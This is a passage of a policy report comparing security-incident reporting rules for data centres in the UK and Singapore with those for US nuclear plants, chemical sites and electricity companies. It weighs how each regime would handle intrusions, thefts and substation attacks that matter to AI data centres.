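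After the full report, the operator would have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed and tell them what happened. This would be a new right for tenants, but the operator could take its full 72 hours to report before telling them. A developer that wants to change its encryption keys on the first night will still need a contract that requires faster notice.

As introduced, the Bill set maximum fines of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches, and £10 million or 2% for lesser ones, whichever is higher in each case. The Lords have since amended the Bill, so some details may have changed.

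Companies had complained that the existing regulations were unclear about when an incident was serious enough to report. The UK government replied that it would consult on thresholds and set them in secondary legislation before the duty begins. It also promised to keep the burden down and to look for savings for businesses that report in several countries. This is a reasonable answer, but it does not settle which break-ins companies would have to report. Read literally, the phrase "could have had" might cover every cage door left unlocked overnight. Thresholds based mainly on outages and numbers of users could exclude an intrusion at a training site, where there may be no outage and only one user.

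The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November 2026. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the Bill as going through Parliament, and the Bill does not seem to have received Royal Assent by early December. Even after Royal Assent, operators would not have to start reporting at once. MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the government plans to phase in the duties. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance website, forecasts that they will take effect around 2028, but this is not an official date.

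The UK government also tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later legislation will set out the details. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the amendment covers burglaries.

### Singapore's licences

Singapore's Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. It requires large data centres and cloud companies to hold a licence from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's digital regulator. The threshold for data centres is 10 megawatts of computing equipment, so about two-thirds of Singapore's 70 or so data centres will need a licence (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, Straits Times). Cloud companies need one if they earn an average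 of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. A separate licence, for sites of 3 megawatts or more, covers energy efficiency.

The accidents that prompted the law explain much of its design. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), an announcement by the digital ministry, mentions a power surge, a cooling failure and a fire, none of which was an attack. The cooling failure, in October 2023, disrupted banks for more than 12 hours and caused 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions to fail. In *Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the Committee of Supply Debate 2025*, Puthucheary (2025), a minister, told Parliament that the government wanted reports of disruptions so that it could learn from them and help with recovery.

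Licence holders will have to protect their sites physically as well as digitally, but they will have to notify IMDA only of specified cybersecurity incidents and service disruptions. An explosion that stops the cooling would presumably count as a disruption. An intrusion that disrupts nothing would count only if it were also a cybersecurity incident. Singapore's existing Cybersecurity Act defines that as an unauthorised act "on or through" a computer that harms its security. If the new rules follow the same definition, swapping a part in a server could qualify, but just walking past the server would not. Lee reported that the detailed rules were not yet finished, so IMDA could still add break-ins. The rules will also have to set the reporting deadlines.

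Ownership may narrow the duty further. During the July consultation, companies objected to being responsible for equipment they do not control. According to MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), the government agreed and said the rules would not cover customers' own equipment in shared data centres if it was beyond the operator's control. This is fair to operators, who cannot inspect a customer's servers, but the tampering that a developer fears most happens inside those servers, and the developer may have no duty to IMDA either. As in the EU, sites that a company uses only for its own internal purposes are exempt.

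Companies also asked for clear thresholds for reportable incidents and practical deadlines, and MDDI promised to consult them again before settling the requirements. They also complained about having to report the same event twice, under the new law and under the Cybersecurity Act. The government agreed that where the two sets of rules are similar, a company will report once, to IMDA, which will pass the information on. *Singapore's proposed Digital Infrastructure Act*, by the law firm CMS, noted that the Cybersecurity Act's rules for major digital infrastructure were not yet in force.

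Some members of Parliament asked whether the law would drive investment to neighbouring countries. Tan Kiat How, the minister in charge of the Bill, replied that clear rules give businesses certainty while leaving the government room to adjust the details. He had also argued that Singapore's guidelines of February 2025 were voluntary and so could not ensure consistent results, according to AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026). IMDA will be able to fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. For a cloud company that just meets the revenue threshold, 10% would be about S$10 million.

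### The three systems compared

| | European Union | United Kingdom (Bill) | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Still a Bill; duties perhaps from 2028 | Passed; detailed rules unfinished |
| In-house training sites | Outside the data-centre rules | Covered from 10 MW | Exempt |
| Main triggers | Outage, malicious compromise of data, compromised physical access | Significant impact, or an incident that could have had one | Specified cyber incidents and disruptions |
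| Deadlines | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | 24 hours and 72 hours | Not yet set |
| Recipient | National authority or response team | Ofcom and the NCSC | IMDA |
| Stranger at a rack, nothing taken | Report | Probably report | Probably no report |
| Maximum fine | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the largest operators | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore |

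The EU's rules on telling customers are weaker than the UK's. Under NIS2, an operator must inform its customers, where appropriate, of significant incidents that are likely to harm the service it provides to them. If a spy copies a tenant's weights without disrupting power or cooling, the operator could argue that its service was unharmed and that it had to tell only the authorities. The British test is whether the incident has probably harmed the customer, so it would cover the tenant. Singapore may later require operators to tell users about disruptions, Lee reported, but it has not decided to.

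None of the three requires operators to publish their reports. In the EU, an authority can inform the public after consulting the operator, or make the operator do so, if this would help people deal with an incident or is otherwise in the public interest. Member states also send anonymised summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, every three months. British regulators would send the NCSC yearly totals, and could publish details of an incident only if this was necessary to prevent similar ones and passed strict confidentiality tests. Singapore does not seem to have announced any rule on publication.

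Sharing between governments may be limited too. Telecompaper reports that the British government has committed to restricting international sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Under that limit, Ofcom could warn US or Irish authorities about a gang of chip thieves, but apparently not authorities in Singapore.

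## How do nuclear plants report security events?

A US nuclear plant has 15 minutes to send its first report if it is responding to an attack, and four hours if it finds an intruder inside its fence. A data centre operator in the EU may have 24 hours to send its first report of an intruder in the server hall.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear sites, sets these deadlines in sections 73.1200 to 73.1215 of its regulations. The current text is in eCFR's *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* (2023), part of the government's online copy of federal rules. It covers power reactors, stores of spent fuel, other sites that hold plutonium or enriched uranium, and shipments of these materials. The licensee, the company that holds the NRC licence, must make the reports. In a rented server hall, by contrast, the operator, the tenant and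 the guards' employer may each think that one of the others should report an incident.

### Four deadlines and a log

| Deadline | Main triggers | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The plant starts a security response to an actual or imminent attack; officials warn of an attack expected within 12 hours | When the response starts or the warning arrives |
| One hour | Reason to believe that someone has stolen nuclear material, significantly damaged a reactor or interrupted its operation by tampering, or has tried or threatened to; a warning of an attack more than 12 hours away | Discovery |
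| Four hours | An unauthorised person enters or tries to enter the protected area; someone brings in contraband; a guard's weapon goes missing; the plant finds a new weakness that could defeat its defences | Discovery |
| Eight hours | A security failure that could let someone in, if the plant has not compensated for it in time; tampering that does not interrupt the reactor's operation | Discovery |
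| 24 hours, in the plant's own log | A similar failure that the plant did compensate for in time; more than five rounds of live ammunition lost inside | Discovery |

The protected area is the zone inside the plant's security fence. Compensating for a failure means putting a temporary substitute in place, such as a guard beside a broken camera. Plants make all the notifications in the first four rows by telephone to an NRC operations centre that is open day and night.

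Nuclear plants must report failed attempts as well as successful ones. If someone tries to climb the fence and fails, the plant has four hours to report it, whereas NIS2 would probably not require an EU data centre to report the same attempt. A plant also has four hours to report any police response likely to bring questions from the press, apart from minor matters such as traffic accidents, presumably because the NRC wants to hear about these events before journalists do.

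Shipments have similar deadlines. If a plant loses track of a shipment of the most dangerous material, it must report the loss within an hour, and report finding the shipment within an hour of doing so. The licensee responsible for the shipment or the control centre that tracks it must make the report, which avoids the kind of doubt that the Oakland truck theft raised about who should report.

### Why help comes first

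Fifteen minutes gives a plant little time to both fight off an attack and notify the NRC, so it may call the local police or begin its own defence first, provided it notifies the NRC as soon as possible afterwards. This is sensible, because the police can send armed officers within minutes and the NRC can't. The NRC can, however, alert other plants, and the deadline is presumably so short because an attack on one plant could be the first of several.

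The call can take less than a minute. The plant has to give its name, the type of attack, and whether the attack is imminent, in progress or over. The NRC may then ask the plant to keep a knowledgeable person on an open line, but the plant can first finish making the reactor safe, putting its defences in place and asking for police help. If the warning came from the NRC, the plant doesn't have to report that it has responded.

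The longer deadlines have no such exception, probably because an hour leaves time for both calls. Some plants may hold machine guns and other restricted weapons. If one of these weapons disappears, the plant must immediately tell the federal firearms agency. It then has an hour to tell the NRC, and must tell the local police within 48 hours of discovering the loss.

These deadlines still apply when a report contains secret information. In an emergency, a plant may share Safeguards Information, the legally protected details of its defences, over an ordinary telephone. Classified information normally requires a secure line, but if that line is down, the plant must still call on time and leave out the classified details.

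### A stranger inside the fence

Suppose a patrol at a nuclear plant finds a man without a badge beside a pump house in the protected area at 02:10 on 3 March. He follows the guards' instructions.

The security supervisor first has to decide whether this is an attack. If she thinks it is and starts the plant's contingency response at 02:12, the plant has until 02:27 to notify the NRC. She decides that it isn't, because the man is alone, unarmed and nowhere near the reactor controls. That gives her four hours from the discovery, until 06:10, to notify the NRC. She calls the sheriff at 02:15 and the NRC at 02:50. She could have waited another three hours, but had little reason to, because a plant can withdraw a mistaken notification with another phone call.

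At 04:00 technicians find that no alarm sounded because a fence sensor failed at 23:30, and nobody posted a guard to watch that stretch. A failure like this has its own eight-hour reporting deadline. Plants don't have to repeat a notification, but they must phone in significant new information, so the supervisor calls again. If the technicians had instead found a half-cut cable leading to the reactor's cooling pumps, the plant would have had reason to believe that the man had attempted serious damage, and the one-hour deadline would have applied.

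If the sheriff concludes that the man was drunk and climbed the fence for a bet, the plant may want to retract its notification. To do so, it would have to call the same operations centre, identify the report and give a reason. Acceptable reasons include that the first information was wrong, that the event was never reportable, or that it belonged only in the plant's log. One of the rule's examples is a police finding that nobody meant any harm.

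The plant's case is weak, even though that example seems to fit, because unauthorised entry triggers the four-hour notification whatever the motive, and this man did get in. The case would be much stronger if he had turned out to be a contractor who had dropped his badge. The notification stands, and the plant has 60 days, until 2 May, to send a written follow-up report.

The report opens with a short abstract, followed by a narrative clear enough for a reader who knows nuclear security but not this plant. The narrative must cover the points below where they apply.

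| Required content | Entry in this case |
|---|---|
| When the event happened and when the plant discovered it | Sensor failed at 23:30 on 2 March; man found at 02:10 and fault at 04:00 on 3 March |
| Equipment and procedures affected | Fence sensor; procedure for posting guards |
| Environmental conditions, if relevant | Heavy rain |
| Root cause | Water in a connector |
| Human error, including poor procedures or training | Alarm operator mistook the fault signal for a routine test |
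| Relevant earlier events, and whether the last correction was inadequate | The connector leaked in November, and the new seal did not hold |
| Whether the failure is a recurring one | Yes |
| Compensatory measures | Guard posted at 04:05 |
| Corrective actions and their completion dates | New connectors by 30 April; retraining by 30 June |

The November entry is perhaps the most useful, because a plant that repaired the same connector badly once may have repaired others badly too, whereas an intruder who climbed a fence for a bet is unlikely to come back. A final entry of "door repaired" would not satisfy this rule.

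If the manufacturer finds in June that the cause was a software fault, the plant has to send a complete new report with the changes marked, not just an addendum, so anyone who opens the file later finds one full account. If the plant had retracted its notification before writing the report, it would not have had to write one. If it retracts the notification after submitting the report, it has to send a revised report that documents the retraction.

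The plant then closes the file but keeps its copy of the report for three years or until its licence ends, whichever is later.

The plant would not have had to telephone the NRC if the alarm operator had posted a guard in time and nobody had climbed the fence. Instead, it would have had 24 hours to record the sensor failure in its log, with almost the same details as a follow-up report, including the root cause. The log is meant to help the plant spot trends in its small failures, and NRC inspectors can read it.

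### Suspicious activity

Suppose that two nights earlier, a guard saw a car stop twice on the public road while its driver photographed the fence. No one entered or tried to enter, so no deadline in the table would apply, but the plant would still have to consider filing a suspicious activity report.

It has four hours from noticing the behaviour to assess it and make any report. The calls go in a fixed order:

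1. the local police
2. the local field office of the FBI
3. the NRC
4. the local air traffic control tower, if a drone or other aircraft is involved

The order roughly follows who can act soonest. A police officer may still be able to stop the car, while the FBI can check whether the same car has appeared elsewhere. The NRC uses the reports to judge the threat to all the sites it licenses. It says it wants them because people planning an attack tend to go through predictable stages, such as gathering information and watching the site, when the authorities can still disrupt the plan.

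Other examples in the rule are testing the plant's security systems, getting staff to talk about its defences, and flying a drone nearby in a way that suggests surveillance. For some uranium enrichment plants, which use secret technology, the list also includes deliberately leaving a tour group and photographing sensitive equipment without permission.

Plants do not have to report behaviour that seems innocent, and they may use their knowledge of the area to decide. For example, guards at a plant beside a lake will recognise the regular anglers. This leaves a lot to judgement, but without it the police would receive reports of harmless activities such as birdwatching. Plants must also identify contacts at the FBI and the air traffic control tower in advance and include their details in written procedures, so that staff do not have to look for them during an incident.

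### Why the single deadline went

Before 2023, plants had one hour to make any physical-security notification. That was slow for an armed attack, and it needlessly rushed reports of lesser problems, such as a failed sensor that nobody had exploited. NRC (2023) replaced the single deadline with several based on how serious the event is, including a new 15-minute deadline for reporting an attack. It expected the change to give plants more flexibility in most cases.

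The NRC also made suspicious activity reports compulsory. Plants had been making them voluntarily, but it found that plants differed in what they reported and how quickly. This is evidence about voluntary reporting in general, because nuclear plants have trained guards, a single regulator and strong reasons to cooperate with it, and the regulator still concluded that it could not rely on voluntary reports.

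The reform took a long time. In 2006, the NRC proposed changes to its notification rules in a package that also dealt with guards' firearms. It left the notification changes out of a 2009 security rule because the firearms part was not ready, then proposed both again in 2011. Plants had to comply with the final version by 8 January 2024. The NRC estimated that the whole rule, including the firearms provisions, would cost the industry and the NRC about $3 million, a small sum for an industry of this size.

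Plants still found parts of the rule hard to follow. Some asked for exemptions from certain deadlines, definitions and the procedure for contacting control towers. The NRC dealt with many of these complaints by revising its guidance in 2024, but the rest needed a change to the rule.

### What the 2026 proposal would change

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months. The security part of that overhaul came out in June 2026. The NRC proposal would keep all four deadlines but would change what happens around them:

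- Plants would no longer write a follow-up report after a 15-minute or an eight-hour notification.
- They would keep reports and logs for three years or until the licence ends, whichever is earlier rather than later.
- An authorised weapon that a guard leaves unattended would go in the log, while a lost weapon would keep its four-hour deadline.
- Plants could change the order of calls about suspicious activity if the circumstances justified it, and would contact the "applicable" aviation office instead of the local control tower.
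- Telling the police about suspicious activity would no longer trigger a four-hour notification to the NRC as well.
- Theft of spent fuel or high-level waste from a site would join the one-hour list, which at present mentions such thefts only for shipments.
- A cyberattack that stops security equipment from doing its job would get an eight-hour deadline, in place of a separate set of cyber notifications.

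Most of these are reasonable fixes, but the change to follow-up reports matters more. The NRC argues that its inspectors would arrive quickly after an attack and document the event themselves, so a report 60 days later would add little. This argument is fairly convincing. For events that must be reported within eight hours, which the NRC considers less significant, it proposes to rely on the next routine inspection.

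A gap in the records weakens this second argument. A plant does not have to log an event it has already notified the NRC about, and the proposal keeps that exemption. If a sensor fails and the plant posts a guard in time, these rules would require a written entry with the root cause. Oddly, they would require only a phone call if the plant forgot to post the guard, which is worse. The plant's general duty to track and correct faults might still produce a written account, and an inspector could ask for one.

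The proposal would also narrow the definition of contraband by removing its wording on electronic devices. Plants must report contraband in the protected area within four hours, so a hidden recorder that now counts as contraband might no longer fall under that deadline. The NRC reasons that such devices threaten information rather than the plant, and that the rules on classified material already cover them. Under the same proposal, plants would have to report any actual or suspected loss of classified information within an hour and send a written account within 48 hours. A recorder that captured only unclassified conversations could fall outside both rules.

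NRC (2026) described the whole package as a move from detailed instructions to standards based on results. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the old regulations reflected past threats and technologies, and that the new ones would remove "unnecessary burden without compromising security". The NRC estimates that the package will save $45.2 million a year, but reporting probably accounts for a small part of that, because the package also covers guard training, drug testing and staff fatigue.

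The main criticism is that plants could dismiss their armed response forces and rely on the local police. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, raises it in its statement *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, argues that the police have other priorities, could arrive late and lack the training to defend a plant. He also accuses the NRC of accepting attacks that release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The group does welcome stronger protection for certain fuels that terrorists could use in a weapon.

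Lyman's criticism bears on event notifications, though he does not mention them. If a plant had no armed responders of its own, calling the police would be its main defence, and any delay in doing so would matter much more. He also points out that the NRC recently abolished its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. As of August 2026, the reporting rules still required plants to send that office's director a copy of every follow-up report. Some other part of the NRC presumably reads them now, but a plan to replace written reports with inspections depends on having enough security specialists.

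The NRC does not seem to have finalised the proposal by early December 2026. Comments closed on 27 July. In March, officials had said they were on course to finish the overhaul by the order's deadline of 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September the expected date for the security rule had moved to 12 January 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker that uses the NRC's own schedule. Other parts of the overhaul were late too. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that the first major change to the reactor regulations under the order came only in late October and concerned reactor designs. If the NRC keeps to the January date and its proposed transition periods, plants will have to comply by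 about 11 July 2027. Until then the 2023 rules apply.

### How many events, and who can see them

It is hard to find out how often plants report security events, because the NRC does not seem to publish a yearly count of security notifications broken down by reporting deadline. The NRC posts many event notices on its website, but it has to protect any follow-up report that contains Safeguards Information, so a count of the public documents would give only a minimum.

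The cost estimates for the two rules are not much help either. In 2023 the NRC decided against putting a money value on all the benefits, partly because it would have had to estimate how often security events happen. In its 2026 paperwork estimate, the security regulations lead to a net two fewer reports a year and save one hour of reporting. This might mean that 15-minute and eight-hour events are very rare, or that the NRC counts the time spent on follow-up reports elsewhere, because reactors file them on a form with its own paperwork approval. The estimated saving in record-keeping is much larger, at about 25,700 hours a year.

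In November 2015 the NRC issued separate rules for notifying it of cyberattacks, but by June 2026 no plant had used them. Plants had instead reported cyber events through the ordinary safety and security channels, which shows that a special reporting channel can go unused for a decade if people already have another way to report. The number of reports made under the cyber rules therefore doesn't measure how many attacks there were.

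### Britain's simpler rule

Britain sets one deadline for all security events. Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, a site must report an event to the Office for Nuclear Regulation as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of learning of it. The list of reportable events is similar to the American one and includes unauthorised entry, attempted entry, and the theft or loss of nuclear material.

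British plants report security events "as soon as practicable", so nobody has to decide at two in the morning whether an intruder must be reported within 15 minutes or four hours. The drawback is that this wording gives a tired supervisor less guidance than a fixed deadline. In the case of the drunk man at the pump house, the American plant had to call by 06:10. A British plant would be expected to call promptly, but could argue that calling was practicable only once the day shift had arrived and checked the fence.

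## How do chemical plants and electricity companies report them?

Until July 2023, about 3,200 American chemical sites had to report serious security incidents to the federal government. The law requiring this then expired, and Congress does not seem to have renewed it as of early December 2026. Electricity companies still have to report attacks on their equipment, and the government publishes a summary of their reports. Both industries resemble data centres more than nuclear power does, because they have thousands of commercial sites that vary widely in how much harm an attack could do.

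### How the chemical standards worked

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007, and CISA later ran them. The department first had to find the sites that mattered. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets out how it did so:

1. Each site compared its stocks with a list of dangerous chemicals. The threshold for each chemical depended on how an attacker might use it. For certain chemical-weapon ingredients it was 100 grams in total, while propane in tanks of 10,000 pounds or less did not count at all.
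2. A site at or above any threshold had 60 days to complete an online questionnaire.
3. The department decided whether an attack on the site could seriously harm people, national security or the economy.
4. If so, the site had 90 days to assess its own weaknesses and 120 days to submit a security plan. The department placed it in one of four risk tiers.

By 2023 this process had picked out about 7% of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical sites, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. If a site ignored the questionnaire, the department could presume it was high-risk and eventually order it to close. The government therefore had a list of the most dangerous sites before any incident happened at them, and knew whom to contact if one stopped responding.

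High-risk sites had to meet 18 performance standards, which set goals but let each site choose how to reach them. Standard 15 required a site to report "significant security incidents" to the department and the local police. Under standard 16, it had to identify, investigate, report and record those incidents, along with suspicious activity "in or near the site". Another standard required it to test its security equipment and keep the results, including any faults, for inspectors.

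The regulation did not define "significant". In CISA's *CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS) 15-16*, the agency generally left the decision to the site but listed events that would probably qualify:

- an intentional breach of the perimeter or a restricted area
- an attempt to force or sneak past an access point
- theft, or suspected theft, of a listed chemical
- a fire, explosion or chemical release that needed the emergency services
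- any malicious act against critical computer equipment

Failed attempts could count as reportable incidents, and the site did not have to show a loss. If data centres followed the same list, an operator would report a stranger who forced open the door of a server hall, even if guards stopped him before he reached a rack. CISA's examples of suspicious activity included people photographing the site and an unknown customer who orders a listed chemical and wants to pay in cash.

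In an emergency, a chemical site was to call 911 first and then other agencies, including CISA's 24-hour watch centre. CISA's guidance set no deadline in hours, whereas a nuclear plant has four hours to report an intruder. The guidance left so much to judgement that two sites could find similar holes in their fences and only one of them might report the damage. Inspections partly made up for this, because CISA was supposed to inspect every high-risk site every two years and an inspector could ask how the site had decided what to report.

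### After the law expired

The House voted 409 to 1 to renew the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage of a two-year extension, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). CISA's authority to run the programme expired on 28 July 2023. In Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, the vice president of the chemical inspectors' union said CISA had told the roughly 100 inspectors that they could no longer process reports or deal with emails about the standards.

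The January 2024 edition of the Code still included standards 15 and 16, although the authority to enforce the regulation had ended. RadarFirst's *Cyber Reporting Regulations Transportation* (2024), a software vendor's list of reporting duties, marked the chemical standards as "In Effect". A security manager who relied on either could easily have believed that the duty still existed.

CISA has since lost most of the people who would have read the reports. GAO counted 214 active CISA staff dedicated to chemical security in September 2024 and 52 a year later. The administration's budget proposal for 2026 proposed cutting $40.0 million and 178 posts, partly because the programme had ended, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment FY 2026 CISA Budget* (2026). The agency still runs ChemLock, a voluntary advice programme, but has stopped most of its on-site assessments.

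There is almost no evidence on how well chemical plants have reported security incidents since the lapse, or on whether incidents have risen since 2023. CISA officials told GAO that they had not assessed the effects of ending the programme. GAO also asked for the programme's old data on inspections and violations, but CISA no longer kept it in a reliable form. CISA finished drafting an assessment of the sector's risks in February 2025 but put it on hold while the administration reviewed National Security Memorandum 22. The previous assessment dates from 2015.

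GAO interviewed six chemical companies and three trade associations, which is too few to represent the industry. They said they no longer knew whom to call at CISA. One company recalled an illegal campfire that had spread to its perimeter fence. Its CISA contact at the time had brought in the police, firefighters, social services and the railway company that owned the land next door. Companies had also been able to discuss their weaknesses with such contacts without fearing a penalty. Rebuilding those relationships would take CISA much longer than it would take Congress to restore the duty to report.

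The companies complained most about losing access to the government's terrorist watchlist, which they cannot search themselves. The programme had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary checks, but the Department of Homeland Security disagreed. Resuming the checks would not restore incident reporting, because they concern who may enter a site.

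### Duties that survived

The Code of Federal Regulations excluded port-side sites covered by the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002 from these standards, along with public water systems and sites that the NRC regulates. Port-side chemical plants report to the Coast Guard under a separate rule, 33 CFR 101.305. RadarFirst lists the rule's three triggers as suspicious activity, breaches of security and "transportation security incidents". A company probably has to report someone cutting through the fence of its dockside chemical terminal, but it may not have to tell any federal agency about the same breach at its inland plant, even if both sites hold the same chemical.

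The other reporting duties still in force cover certain thefts and accidents. Companies must report thefts of explosives, and they must report some chemical accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents. These rules would not normally apply to an intruder who stole nothing and did not cause a chemical release.

In the EU, Regulation 2019/1148 gives companies 24 hours to report thefts of explosives precursors, which are chemicals that people can use to make bombs. The rule is narrower than the American standard 15, because a breached fence alone would not trigger it, but it has a fixed deadline, which standard 15 lacked.

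### The electricity industry's form

Electricity companies own large numbers of substations, where transformers raise or lower the voltage, and many have no staff on site. The companies' main report to the federal government is form DOE-417, which the Department of Energy's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* reproduces. The deadlines for physical incidents are:

| Deadline | Trigger or content |
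|---|---|
| One hour after the incident | An attack that causes major interruptions or impacts to critical facilities or operations |
| Six hours after the incident | An attack that could affect the reliability of the power system; vandalism aimed at any part of a security system |
| 24 hours after the company recognises the incident, or the end of the next business day, whichever is later | Damage from actual or suspected deliberate action; a threat that could disrupt normal operation; a suspicious device or activity |
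| 72 hours | Final report, with the cause, the damage and the action taken |

A vandal who breaks a camera can trigger a faster report than one who damages electrical equipment. This is sensible, because someone who disables a camera may be preparing to come back.

The two shortest deadlines are hard to meet at sites without staff because they run from the time of the incident. Suppose someone shoots at a transformer at 02:00 without cutting the power, and a repair crew finds the bullet holes at 09:00. If the shooting could have affected the system's reliability, the six-hour deadline passed an hour before anyone knew about the shooting. An attack that cuts the power is easier to report on time because the control room will see the failure at once. During a crisis, the company may telephone the department and send the form later.

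The longest deadline for a first report can fall just before the deadline for the final report, or even after it. If a company discovers minor sabotage while it is happening, at 17:00 on a Friday, its first report is due by 16:00 on Monday, because the form treats 16:00 as the end of the business day. The final report is due an hour later. If Monday is a public holiday, the first report isn't due until Tuesday, but the final report is still due on Monday.

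Companies also tick boxes for the suspected cause, such as gunfire, arson, explosives, theft, drones, trespassing or surveillance. The Department of Energy's *DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, the instructions for the form, counts an event as a physical attack if the company suspects that it was deliberate and it either disrupted operations or was meant to harm national security. The department estimates that the whole form takes 1.8 hours to complete on average. A company that fails to respond can be fined up to $12,531 a day for each violation.

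The industry has a second duty under EOP-004, a reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC is a non-governmental body that a federal regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), has certified to set and enforce standards for the main power grid. *Event Reporting*, as the standard is titled, covers seven kinds of organisation, including the owners and operators of power plants and transmission lines. Each must have a written plan that identifies who will receive its reports, such as NERC, the police and the body that coordinates its part of the grid. The deadline is the same as in the third row of the table, and NERC accepts the DOE-417 form in place of its own.

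Under EOP-004, a company has to report a theft only if it disrupts the normal operation of the equipment. This means NERC does not receive a report every time someone steals copper. The same exemption would work poorly for AI data centres, where a stolen drive may matter far more than any lost service.

An electricity company can tick a box on the DOE-417 form to send copies to NERC, CISA and the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which NERC runs. A data-centre operator with 30 tenants has no similarly easy way to share a report with everyone who needs it.

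FERC has approved a new version, EOP-004-5, according to the American Public Power Association. It changes how companies report sudden losses of generation, particularly from solar, wind and batteries. According to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) from IESO, which runs Ontario's grid, the new version covers the same seven kinds of organisation, so it still does not cover data centres. An agenda for NERC's board (2026) also included a revised physical-security standard and an update on very large electricity users. NERC may eventually bring data centres under some of its rules, but an agenda item is little evidence of that.

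### Counting attacks on the grid

The Department of Energy publishes yearly tables of incidents and lists them on its *Electric Disturbance Events (DOE-417)* page. One entry in its *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2019) concerns an "Actual Physical Attack" in Michigan at 11:10 on 14 January 2019. The entry gives the state, the grid region and the trigger, and records the lost power and the number of affected customers as unknown. It does not name the company or the substation.

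Such counts can be misleading, as recent figures for the western grid show. *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025), by WECC, which oversees that grid's reliability, reports 220 physical security incidents in 2024, up from 107 in 2023. Attacks do not seem to have doubled, since WECC attributes most of the rise to a single organisation that reported many more minor incidents. The total includes assaults, gunfire, intrusion, vandalism, theft and suspicious activity, so a report of a stranger with a camera can count the same as a damaged transformer.

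E-ISAC grades incidents from Level 0 to Level 3. Most incidents in 2024 were Level 1, meaning crimes that had no effect on the grid, and far fewer than 1% were Level 3. If the same share of WECC's 220 incidents had been Level 3, there would have been about two at most. The two organisations classify incidents differently, so this is only a rough guide.

National totals could count some attacks twice, because a utility and the organisation that balances supply and demand in its area may each report the same attack, although the department lets them file together. The totals also miss some incidents, because an intruder who leaves no damage at an unstaffed substation may go unnoticed, and some thefts are exempt from NERC's standard. Companies must choose between labels such as "vandalism" and "physical attack", so counting only the incidents labelled as attacks will miss some deliberate damage.

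The public also cannot see some of the most useful analysis. Ball (2025), in *Testimony of Michael Ball*, told a House subcommittee that E-ISAC shares information with more than 1,900 members and partners. But E-ISAC's report on the physical incidents that affected the grid in 2024 and 2025 is restricted, and the page for it at WaterISAC, the water industry's equivalent group, is locked to outsiders (*E-ISAC Physical Security Report*, 2026). Outsiders therefore see totals inflated by trivial events but not the analysis of serious ones that members receive.

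### When someone attacks a data centre's substation

The duty to report an attack on a substation depends largely on who owns it:

| Owner | DOE-417 | EOP-004 |
|---|---|---|
| An electricity company | Yes | Yes, if the substation is part of the main grid |
| A data-centre operator that only buys electricity | Probably not | Probably not |
| A company with at least 300 megawatts of generation dedicated to particular customers | Yes | Only if it is also one of the seven kinds of organisation |

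The explosion at Salt River Project's Mesa substation, on a Sunday in June 2026, falls under the first row. The company had six hours to report it if it could have affected the reliability of the power system, or until at least 16:00 on Monday if it counted only as deliberate damage. In either case, these rules did not require Salt River Project to tell the nearby data centre. A data centre operator will notice if its power fails, but it may never hear about a stranger who, the week before, walked around the substation that supplies it.

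Some data centres now own their substations. An operator that only buys electricity does not distribute it to the public, so it is probably not an "electric utility" under the department's definition. If someone attacks its substation, the electricity company may see only that a large customer has suddenly stopped drawing power. An uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts for 15 minutes has its own one-hour deadline on the DOE-417 form, so the electricity company might have to report the loss and tick "unknown" as the cause, even though the operator's guards know about the attack. A 100-megawatt site is below that threshold, so the company might not have to report its loss at all.

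The third row matters for AI because some developers want power plants beside their data centres. An attack on a 400-megawatt gas plant that serves only an AI campus would have to be reported if it met one of the triggers, but the same attack on a 250-megawatt plant might not. It is unclear whether a large site's emergency diesel generators count towards the 300-megawatt threshold. Nuclear plants are exempt because they report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

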